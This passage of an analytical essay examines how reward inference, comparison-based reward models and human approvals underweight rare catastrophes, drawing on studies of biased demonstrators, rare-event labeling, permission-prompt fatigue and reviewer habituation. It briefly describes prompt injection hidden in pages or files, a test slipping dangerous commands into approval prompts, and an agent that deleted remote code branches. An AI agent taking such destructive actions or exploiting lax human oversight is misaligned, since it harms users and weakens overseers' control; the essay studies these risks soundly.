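The difference can be much larger in a new situation. Suppose the system finds a bolder shortcut that gains 10 and has a 1-in-15 chance of the catastrophe. With the inferred penalty for the catastrophe, the shortcut is worth 10 − 8.2 = 1.8, so the system takes it. Its true value is about −57. Almost every worker who took this shortcut 100 times would suffer the catastrophe, so workers would soon learn to avoid it, and a clone would have few examples to copy. The inferred penalty fits how people behave when the risk is 1 in 500, but the system applies it to every risk.

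With b = 1, the system would look for ways to cause the catastrophe. A developer would probably notice this and require the cost to be at least zero. The method would then infer a cost of exactly zero, and the system would ignore the catastrophe.

Optimization helps when most demonstrators are careful. If only 18% of workers took the shortcut, the inferred cost at b = 2 would be 877. That is still too low, but it is above 500, so the system would always do the check and cause no catastrophes. A sampling clone would cause about 360 catastrophes per million decisions.

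### Thinking it unlikely or not minding it

The workers' choices depend on the decision weight of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss they assign to it. With b = 2, that product has to be 0.247 for them to take the shortcut 82% of the time. One worker may treat the catastrophe as a 1-in-4,050 event and assign it a loss of 1,000, while another uses the true odds and assigns it a loss of 123. Only the first is making a mistake they need protecting from, because the second is getting what they want.

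Rawat and Rust explain that choices reveal only differences between the values of actions, which is too little to determine both what people want and what they expect to happen. Many methods fill the gap by assuming that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong and possibly dubious assumption. Under this assumption, the workers' neglect of the rare event is mistaken for evidence that the event matters little to them.

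Theoretical work confirms that this error is more serious than a wrong b. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the noisily rational model still ranks policies correctly when b is wrong, but tolerates no other kind of error. In the example, changing b changes the cost but not the ranking, which always puts the shortcut first. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), none of the standard models of human choice is robust to wrong assumptions about how likely each result of an action is. A worker who neglects the catastrophe acts as if those probabilities were different, so the company's model contains this kind of error.

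#### Varying the odds and the stakes

The company could try to separate belief from preference by recording people at different levels of risk. Suppose it adds a machine on which the catastrophe has a 1-in-100 chance. After 100 shortcuts there, 37% of workers would have seen no loss, and we again assume that only they keep taking the shortcut. Fitting both rates gives a b of about 2.0 and a cost of about 127. The extra data determines b but seems to confirm the wrong cost.

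On a third machine, with a risk of 1 in 50, about 13% of the workers would still take the shortcut, while the fitted model predicts 4%. The company would then know that its model of the workers was wrong, but not how much they mind the catastrophe. If the workers simply treated every risk as an eighth of its true size, the company couldn't detect even the error, because their choices would match those of people who knew the odds and minded the loss an eighth as much.

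Varying what people stand to gain or lose in each outcome is more promising. Suppose the company offers insurance that pays 100 if the catastrophe happens. The insurance is worth 0.20 to a worker who uses the true odds and about 0.025 to one who treats the event as 1 in 4,050, however much each minds the catastrophe. A bonus for taking the shortcut would not distinguish the two workers, because both would change their minds at the same amount.

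Batra (2026) proves in *From Optimal Actions to World Models* that if we know the best action for every possible reward, and rewards may depend on what happens next, we can usually recover the probabilities of the outcomes. Rewards that depend only on the current situation and the action are not enough. If people act optimally given their beliefs, the recovered probabilities should be the ones they act on. Real workers, however, make mistakes and can answer only so many questions. A written insurance offer would also describe the accident to them, which may change the weight they give it, and that weight is what the company is trying to measure.

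#### Asking people, or watching them after an accident

Asking workers how likely they think the catastrophe is could make the inference worse. The students in Barron and Ursino's experiment put the chance of losing 20 at 27%, when it was actually 15%, yet they usually preferred that gamble to a certain loss of 3. A noisily rational person who believed the chance was 27% would prefer the gamble only if the possible loss were below 3/0.27, or about 11. At the true probability, the limit would be 3/0.15, or 20. Using the students' stated beliefs would therefore move the inferred loss further from the actual loss of 20.

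How people respond to an accident can show how much they mind the loss, regardless of how likely it was. A worker who gives up a lot to repair a loss, or to prevent one that is certain to happen, must mind it. Someone who knew the odds and didn't mind the loss would have little reason to change their behavior afterward. The young drivers who drove more gently after a severe collision seem to have minded it more than their earlier driving suggested. But people can learn about the risk from a crash as well as be frightened by it, and few recordings contain an accident.

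The ambiguity is also easier to resolve when the goal is obvious. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players, co-written by Rust, which assumed that servers care only about winning the game. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer how the players believed each serve direction affected their chance of winning. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' mistakes. Few jobs have a goal this easy to state, and how much a worker wants to avoid a rare accident is usually what we are trying to measure.

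### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Between 2019 and 2022, three studies by Anca Dragan's group at the University of California, Berkeley, and its collaborators tested how a demonstrator's biases affect reward inference. The studies mainly used simulated people, because researchers can't check an inferred reward without knowing the true one.

#### When a bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, gave simulated people various biases and had them act in 20 small random tasks. Each task had ten situations, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A learner watched up to 30 steps of behavior and worked out how probable each reward function was.

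When the learner knew the demonstrator's bias, almost every kind of bias, at some strength, let it infer rewards better than it could from a perfectly rational demonstrator. The exception was a distortion of gains and losses, which did not improve inference at any strength tested.

The shortcut task shows why this is possible. A perfectly rational worker always does the check if the catastrophe costs more than 500, so we can't tell from their choices whether it costs 600 or 600,000. A worker who sometimes slips will slip less often as the cost rises, so how often they slip is evidence of how high the cost is.

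Chan and colleagues found the same effect in simulated driving. A driver had to merge into another lane, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on maintaining speed. Drivers who planned far ahead behaved much the same with all four weights, so their behavior revealed almost nothing about which one they had. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake, which revealed their preference.

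When the learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guess. The same problem arises with the workers in the shortcut task. Before seeing any recordings of them, the company might have guessed that a catastrophe was very bad, but it would conclude otherwise after seeing the recordings.

One of the biases was an "illusion of control", which replaces each probability p with

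pⁿ / (sum of pⁿ over all outcomes)

When n is above 1, the person underweights rare events. The best-performing version in the random tasks had n = 0.1, which overweights them, so the result doesn't show that neglect is especially informative. The formula still offers a way to correct for neglect. If b is 2 and the true cost is 1,000, workers with n of about 1.34 would take the shortcut 82% of the time. A company that knew both numbers would recover the true cost, but small errors in n matter a great deal:

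| Assumed n | Inferred cost when b = 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 (no distortion) | 123 |
| 1.2 | 427 |
| 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| 1.5 | about 2,750 |
| 2 | about 61,000 |

Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias often beat assuming noisy rationality, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. This is less reassuring for rare catastrophes, because a company that assumed n = 1.2 would have the type of bias right and still train its system to take the shortcut.

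#### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to infer rewards without assuming a particular bias in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, then used it to infer the person's rewards. Demonstrations alone cannot determine both the planning and the rewards, so they needed an extra assumption. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards and used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. In another version, they assumed that the person was close to optimal and learned the planning and the rewards together.

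The people moved around a grid where some squares were good, some were bad, and a move sometimes went sideways. The "overconfident" ones, who underestimated the chance of this, most resemble workers who neglect a rare event. The table shows what share of the maximum reward a system obtained when it planned with the inferred rewards.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume noisily rational | Learn bias from known rewards | Learn bias and rewards together |
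|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 7% | 84% | 79% | 86% |

Learning the bias helped on average, but much less for overconfident demonstrators. When overconfident demonstrators also made random errors, learning the bias from known rewards did worse than assuming they were noisily rational. The neural network was also an imprecise planner. For demonstrators with no bias, an exact planner that assumed optimality obtained 98% of the maximum reward, compared with 87% for the network trained on known rewards.

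A demonstrator's neglect of dangers also matters less in this test. Shah and colleagues point out that a system can do well in these grids if it learns where the best square is, and an overconfident person still heads there. To succeed in the shortcut task, a system must learn the penalty for something the demonstrators hardly ever encounter.

#### Small errors in the model of the person

No model of human choice will be perfect, so Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. They proved that in tasks with continuous actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward. But their proof depends on the person behaving oddly at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

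They also proved a more hopeful result. It assumes that people's choices respond to the reward in a regular way, so that an action does not fall out of favor and then return as the reward rises. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

(2 / c) × D

where D measures how far the model's choices are from the person's, and c measures how strongly choices respond to the reward.

For rare events, c is very small, because the cost of an unlikely catastrophe has little influence on what people do. In the shortcut task with b = 2, a change in the shortcut rate from 82% to just over 83% moves the inferred cost by 25. If the catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance, the same change would move it by 50,000. So a model of human choice that is accurate enough for everyday preferences may be useless for inferring how much people mind a disaster.

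The experiments by Hong and colleagues used common hazards. In their grids, 30% of moves went in an unintended direction, and simulated people underestimated that figure. The error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model of the person. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers brought their model closer to the way people really played, the inferred location of the pad became more accurate. This is good evidence that better models of people improve reward inference, but it comes from a mistake that players made often, and almost no recording would show neglect of a 1-in-500 loss.

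### Newer methods that allow for attitudes to risk

Rawat and Rust report that there is still relatively little work on whether people's mistakes come from false beliefs or from an inability to find the best action. More researchers have worked on risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, which drops the assumption that people care only about the average result. These methods mostly change the model of how a person values outcomes, not the model of how much weight the person gives to each outcome's probability.

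Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, infer a utility function, which describes how much a person values different total rewards. They find that demonstrations from several environments reduce the ambiguity about which function fits. A utility function can describe someone who dislikes large losses or enjoys gambling. But if the method can adjust only the utility function, it will attribute the workers' neglect to a taste for risk.

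Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a distribution of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number. This could help when an action sometimes has much worse results than usual. But the designers choose the attitude to risk in advance. In the main experiments, the system learns to maximize its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of its worst outcomes, with a risk parameter of 0.05.

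Assuming that demonstrators are cautious can lower the inferred cost of a catastrophe even further. Suppose the company assumes that its workers judge each action by its average over the worst 5% of cases. All the catastrophes fall in that 5%, where they make up 4% of the cases, so the shortcut is worth 1 − 0.04C. Such a worker would take it only if the catastrophe cost less than 25, compared with 500 under the ordinary model.

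A more direct approach is to include decision weights in the model. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, did this for simulated people who compared the actions of a robot moving among pedestrians. For people who followed prospect theory, a learner that estimated the decision weights along with the rewards chose better actions than one that assumed expected value. The simpler learner did better for people who judged actions by expected value, because the extra flexibility only made learning harder.

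The simulated people who followed prospect theory overweighted rare events, as people tend to when they read the odds. Setting one parameter of the weighting formula above 1 would produce underweighting, but Tung and colleagues tested only values below 1. They also represented each action by 50 simulated outcomes. A 1-in-500 collision would be missing from about 90% of such sets, and no choice of decision weights could reveal from those sets how much people mind it.

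## Ratings, comparisons and approvals as training data

The company could also stop recording its workers, ask people to judge the machine's behavior, and train the machine to earn good judgments. Raters can judge the shortcut without taking it, but the human studies suggest that how they learned about its dangers affects which mistakes they make.

A rater who reads a plan that states the odds will probably be too strict, because readers tend to overweight rare events. The formula for described losses gives a 1-in-500 event a weight of 0.0135, so the rater rejects the shortcut whenever the possible loss is above about 74, even though the shortcut is worth taking for any loss below 500. If the plan leaves out the odds, the rater has no stated probability to overweight.

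Raters who watch episodes and see how they end will usually be too lenient, because there is a 96% chance that nothing goes wrong in 20 shortcuts. The few who see a loss will think the shortcut is much more dangerous than it is.

Someone who approves an agent's actions for months will probably become more lenient, like the students who could read the odds but still moved toward the risky option as uneventful rounds went by. Approvers may also get worse feedback than the students did, because the damage from a bad action can appear long after they approved it.

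These predictions are inferences from studies of people choosing between gambles. Only the prediction about approvers has had anything close to a direct test, which Anthropic published in August 2026.

### How comparisons hide a rare disaster

Even unbiased raters can produce a reward model that favors the shortcut. Suppose each label compares the outcomes of one shortcut and one check, and the rater always picks the better outcome. The shortcut has the better outcome unless the catastrophe happens, so the rater prefers it in 99.8% of the labels.

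Developers usually convert such labels into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the earlier formula for raters' picks with β set to 1. It makes the difference between two scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that one option beats the other. If the reward model sees only which action the machine took, the best fit is

r(shortcut) − r(check) = ln(0.998 / 0.002) = ln(499) ≈ 6.2

A machine that maximizes this score takes the shortcut every time. The labels were all correct, but they record how often the shortcut wins and omit how much it loses when it fails. The table shows how little the score depends on the stakes.

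| Size of the loss | Chance of the loss | Expected value of the shortcut | Score advantage of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 in 500 | +0.2 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500 | −1 | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 | −1,999 | 6.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | −9 | 11.5 |

A rarer catastrophe raises the shortcut's score however bad the catastrophe is.

Longer comparisons would help. If each label compared the total from n shortcuts with the total from n checks, the shortcuts would win with probability 0.998ⁿ, at least while n is below 1,000. The same formula applies to a worker who recalls n past shortcuts before choosing. The check would win most of the labels only if n were at least 347, and few raters would watch recordings that long.

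Asking people for ratings instead of choices doesn't help unless the scale goes low enough to reflect how bad a catastrophe is. Suppose raters use a scale from 1 to 7 and give the check a 4, a successful shortcut a 5 and a catastrophe a 1. If one shortcut in 500 ends in catastrophe, the shortcut's average rating is 4.992, which is still higher than the check's. Raters would have to give the catastrophe a rating below −495 to bring that average below 4.

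### Hidden context

The shortcut's score is an example of a general problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. In the shortcut task, the outcome of each attempt is hidden context because the rater sees it but the reward model receives only the action. The rater's history is hidden context too, including whether the shortcut has ever hurt them.

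Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. With only two options, the one that wins more comparisons gets the higher score.

The paper's example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so most comparisons favor answers that omit it. The reward model learns to score those answers higher, even though mentioning the grant would do more good on average because it matters so much to the poorer students.

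Siththaranjan and colleagues show that scores learned from comparisons do rank options by expected value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. The shortcut task breaks this condition because only the shortcut, not the check, can go badly wrong. Many safety decisions have the same structure.

They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by expected value from comparisons alone, however many labels it has. In the first two rows of the table, the shortcut is worth taking if the loss is 400 but not if it is 1,000, yet raters would give the same labels in both cases.

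When the values of the options follow roughly a bell curve, the Borda count compresses very good and very bad values toward the middle. A system trained on the result can resemble a person who underweights rare events, even without any human bias. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the compression is sometimes useful, since giving a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence can be dangerous.

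Their remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. They tested it on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, but the reward model's training data did not show which criterion applied to each pair. On a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. This fell to 13% with a model that estimated a range and ranked answers by a score near the bottom of it. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

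This cautious version would still choose the shortcut, because it judges answers by the score they would exceed 99% of the time, and the shortcut goes wrong only 0.2% of the time. To make it avoid the shortcut, someone would have to lower the cutoff from 1% to below 0.2%, which requires knowing roughly how rare the disaster is.

### Letting the reward model see the outcome

The obvious fix is to include the outcome in the reward model's input. The model then scores three outcomes: a successful shortcut, a check and a catastrophe. Unbiased raters always prefer them in that order, so the model will rank the catastrophe last, but the labels do not determine how far below the others it should score.

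If the labels never contradict each other, the Bradley–Terry model can always fit them a little better by moving the scores further apart. Developers can stop this with a small penalty on large scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do in their analysis. With equal numbers of each comparison, the penalty leaves the three scores evenly spaced, for example at +1, 0 and −1. An agent that maximizes its average score then values the shortcut at

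0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 1 = 0.996

and takes it every time. To make the agent prefer the check, the catastrophe would have to be more than 499 times as far below the check as the successful shortcut is above it.

Labels from inconsistent raters give some information about how far apart two options are in value, because people make more mistakes when the options are close. But at a gap of 10, only about one label in 22,000 is expected to be wrong, so telling a gap of 100 from a gap of 1,000 this way would take more labels than anyone could collect.

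The company could infer the size of the loss from how raters compare gambles. A rater who weighs the odds accurately would consider a 1-in-500 chance of losing 1,000 as bad as a certain loss of 2. But a rater who reads those odds and weights them as 0.0135 would consider it as bad as a certain loss of 13.5. Dividing 13.5 by the true probability, the company would infer that the catastrophe is a loss of 6,750, and its machine would avoid some risks that are worth taking.

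### People who look for rare problems

So far the raters have recognized the catastrophe whenever they saw it, but in practice they often have to find it first, and people are bad at finding things that seldom appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target that appeared in 50%, 10% or 1% of them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence, 16% at 10% and 30% at 1%.

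Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers. Some of these jobs involve targets about as rare as the loss in the shortcut task. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the North American rate at three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with two losses per 1,000 shortcuts.

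People can miss a tumor without having given the possibility too little weight. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention. Some of the effect may even be sensible, because someone trying to minimize errors should say "nothing there" more readily when targets are rare. That policy is wrong when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for finding the rare target help, but that frequency affected people's searching more than reward did when the two favored different targets.

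The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked gave people occasional bursts of trials in which targets were common, with feedback on their answers, but it also caused more false alarms.

#### Annotators and the models they train

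The best evidence that such misses reach a trained model comes from *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026). The task was to decide whether a picture of a white blood cell showed a blast, which in these experiments meant a cancerous cell.

In a reanalysis of an earlier experiment, students missed 51% of the blasts when 10% of the cells were blasts, even though the experimenters had told them the percentage in advance. Taking a majority vote of seven judgments made the result worse, because a vote amplifies any mistake most people make. If every rater independently missed a problem 70% of the time, a majority of seven would miss it 87% of the time.

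Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labeling medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabeled images showed blasts. The researchers varied the share of blasts among the images on which people received feedback, using 20% for some groups and 50% for others. They also varied whether people answered yes or no or gave a probability.

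Individuals who gave yes-or-no answers and saw blasts in 20% of the feedback images missed 35% to 40% of the blasts. Combining nine answers per image reduced the misses to 28%, and image classifiers trained on the combined labels missed 24%. When half of the feedback images showed blasts, both the labels and the classifiers missed fewer blasts but produced more false alarms.

Because the platform assigned users to groups at random, the experiment shows that the mix of feedback changed people's labels and that this carried over to the classifiers. The classifiers missed slightly fewer blasts than the labels did, so they may not have inherited the whole bias. But a 20% event is at the upper limit of what psychologists call rare, and these annotators were recognizing cells rather than deciding whether a risk was acceptable.

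The platform could also correct the labels afterward. Epping and colleagues asked people for probabilities, then used images with known answers to adjust first each person's probabilities and then the crowd's. With blasts in 20% of the feedback images, the adjusted crowd labels missed about 9% of blasts and gave false alarms on about 3% of the other cells. When only the individual probabilities were adjusted, the miss rate was about 55%. The method needs enough known examples of the rare event, and these are harder to get for an accident that has never happened than for blood cells.

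### People who approve an agent's actions

Approving an AI agent's actions involves both problems, because the approver has to notice the dangerous action and then take the danger seriously. The most detailed data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for approval by default before running commands or changing files.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In response, Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, which uses an AI classifier to decide instead of the user (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

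A high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness, because if 97% of the commands are harmless, a careful user will approve 97% of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to say no. But people may reject a plan because they want something else built, so these rejections are weak evidence of how they respond to danger.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

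This fits the prediction that approvers become more lenient with experience, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early on, when they had seen few safe prompts. Only the increase to about 95% could reflect growing neglect, and that increase may also be because people who got through more than 50 prompts were faster or less careful to begin with.

The test covers single sessions, not months of use. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. Anthropic published the result to support replacing their judgment with its classifier. The experiment can't distinguish testers who never noticed the danger from those who noticed it and went ahead. One prompt in 50 was dangerous, a prevalence of 2%, so the low-prevalence effect may account for many of the misses.

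#### Could approvals become training data?

Anthropic does not describe users' approvals as a training signal in its posts on permission prompts. If a developer used them that way, the labels would barely distinguish dangerous commands from ordinary ones. Suppose people approve 97% of ordinary commands and, late in a long session, 95% of dangerous ones, as the figures for users and testers suggest. A reward model that predicts approval would score the two kinds of command at 0.97 and 0.95. An agent trained on those scores would choose a dangerous command over an ordinary one whenever doing so earned more than 0.02 in other reward.

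#### Neglect or better supervision?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows what happens over a longer period. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts.)

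Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in which new users check each action in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Data from the company's own staff give this some support. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, so some of the extra trust was justified.

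Skill may contribute too. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people who know more about the subject of a task get the agent to do more work per instruction. When a session runs into trouble, experts reach a confirmed success 15% of the time and novices 4%. But the study measured knowledge of the task, not time spent with the agent.

The usage figures are equally consistent with growing neglect. A user who has seen hundreds of harmless commands may stop checking them, much as Israeli drivers stopped detaching their radio panels. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because someone who no longer approves each action can object only by interrupting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting.

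The most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users meet these problems often enough to learn from them. Experienced users may therefore get better at catching common mistakes while becoming more lenient about rare ones, and both changes would produce the pattern that Anthropic found.

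Anthropic mentions three further complications: software is unusually easy to test before release, experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the default settings push beginners toward approving each action. The comparison may also leave out some users who experienced serious failures. Someone whose database the agent deleted in their tenth session may have stopped using it, so people with 750 sessions may have been luckier than average.

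#### Reviewers of AI-written code

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. Over a period of at most seven months, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

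In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, and a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the rise in approval rates better than justified trust does, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But better code would produce the same correlation, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have less to comment on. The agents were updated during the study, and the researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved.

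In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied the wording of about 10,000 comments by the same group of reviewers. They confirmed the rise in approvals. The reviewers commented less often, but the study found no clear decline in how varied, technically specific or constructive their comments were. The reviewers don't seem to have stopped reading, although the comments are no evidence about the changes they approved without commenting.

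### Normalization of deviance

Organizations can also get used to a risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organization breaks its safety rules, gets away with it, and comes to treat the lower standard as normal. Her ideas are part of the usual explanation for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length. Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though the models do not follow instructions consistently. Nothing bad happens most of the time, so companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security. They reduce human oversight and let the models take more consequential actions because "it worked last time".

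This resembles the worker who keeps taking the shortcut, but an organization can pass the habit on to people who never had the experience. A new employee who learns that nobody reads the permission prompts may start approving them without having seen any turn out to be safe. If the organization also writes the instructions for raters, its lower standard could affect every label they produce. Rehberger's essay offers an argument but no measurements, and none of the studies of approvals tested whether habits spread this way.

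An organization has an advantage over an individual worker because it can pool experience. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents went too far, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of code. A company with many users can see a 1-in-500 failure often, and if 100,000 uses pass without that failure, it has good reason to relax a rule that was too strict.

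Pooling works less well for the prompt injections that worry Rehberger, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. The loss in the shortcut task has a fixed probability, so it will show up in a long enough record, but an attacker can wait until an organization has stopped checking.

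## Rare-event weighting in language models

A language model learns from text by millions of people, including some who have lived with the risks they write about and many who have only read about them. The human studies therefore don't show whether such a model will give a rare event too much or too little weight.

One reason to expect language models to give rare events too much weight is that people write about what is unusual. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described this reporting bias in 2013. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects it to the general rule that people usually leave out the obvious in conversation. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats Gordon and Van Durme's example that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

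The distortion could be large. Among the company's 10,000 recorded jobs, about 8,200 were shortcuts, and 16 of those ended in a loss. If people wrote up every loss but only one in 100 of the uneventful shortcuts, there would be about 98 accounts, and 16% of them would describe a loss, about 80 times the true rate.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that reporting bias may explain why language models have trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colors of objects, which people seldom state, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. However, accident rates are harder to infer than the typical colors of objects.

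Other training data have the opposite effect and lead models to underweight rare events. A programmer's record of code changes shows every test the programmer skipped but rarely an accident that resulted, so a model that learns to continue such records is close to a behavior clone of an experienced person. Kenneth Payne argues in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) that models pick up human attitudes to risk from language itself. If so, a model might learn both kinds of weighting and use whichever suits the situation.

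### A hundred rounds with feedback

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave language models and people a task of learning from experience. Each participant chose 100 times between two options without knowing the odds, and saw the result of both options after every round. One option always gave 0. The other gained 1 nine times in ten and lost 10 otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 per round. This gamble resembles the shortcut, but its loss is far more common. In a mirror task, the gamble lost 1 nine times in ten and gained 10 otherwise, so it was slightly better on average than the sure 0.

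The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Some runs were ordinary chats, while others repeated the full list of past outcomes in every prompt. The researchers ran each combination 40 times per task, and at least 25 people did each task. The last column of the table shows how often choices in the first task matched the simple rule of picking whichever option did better in the previous round.

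| | Took the gamble with a rare loss | Took the gamble with a rare win | Matched the last-round rule (rare loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 28% | 67% |
| Gemini, chat | 85% | 14% | 94% |
| Gemini, full list | 74% | 16% | 81% |
| GPT, chat | 82% | 49% | 91% |
| GPT, full list | 90% | 33% | 98% |
| The last-round rule itself | 90% | 10% | 100% |

People and models both favored the bad gamble and mostly passed up the good one, as if they gave the rare outcome too little weight. People took the bad gamble 71% of the time, and models took it 90% of the time. Some of this is bad luck rather than neglect, because the two options were close in value. Even someone who kept a perfect average of all 100 rounds would have a 45% chance of ending up with a record in which the bad gamble looked better, but both rates are well above that.

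The likeness disappears in the order of the choices. After the gamble lost 10, the models mostly avoided it for one round and then went back to choosing it as before. People showed the wavy pattern and were most willing to gamble three rounds after a loss. They also reacted to surprises in a way that no model did. Among people who had just chosen the sure 0, 58% switched to the gamble after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it gain 1.

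With k = 3, the earlier formula for recalling k past outcomes predicts that people will take the bad gamble 73% of the time and the good one 27% of the time, very close to what they did. The last-round rule is the same formula with k = 1. In the shortcut task, a machine that followed this rule and always saw how the shortcut turned out would take the shortcut 99.8% of the time and cause 1,996 catastrophes per million decisions. That is more than a clone of the workers would cause and almost as many as a machine that never did the check.

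Another of the tasks suggests that the models ignored nearly everything before the last round, whether it was rare or not. One option paid 9 in half the rounds and the other paid 6 in the rest, so the first was 50% better on average. In the chat versions, both models' choices matched the last-round rule 100% of the time, and they picked the better option in about half the rounds. People picked it 65% of the time.

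The apparent exception, GPT's 49% in the mirror task, probably isn't due to better weighting of rare events. In 92% of rounds, its choices fit a different rule, which is to stay with an option only if it has just paid more than zero. Neither the sure 0 nor the usual loss of 1 is above zero, so following the rule means mostly alternating between the options and taking the gamble about 53% of the time.

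None of this shows that the models inherited neglect from people. Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that the neglect arises instead because a model trained to predict the next word learns that recent text usually matters most. If so, models would neglect rare events in their own experience even if everyone who wrote their training text had weighed such events perfectly.

These were also small models from 2024, chosen partly because they were cheap to run. The instructions required them to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out the calculation of an average first, even when the prompt contained every outcome they needed.

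### Stated odds and lists of past outcomes

Newer models that reason before answering do much better. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between two gambles. Each question either stated the odds or listed 20 or 100 past outcomes for each option. The researchers compared the answers with a benchmark that always picks the option with the higher expected value.

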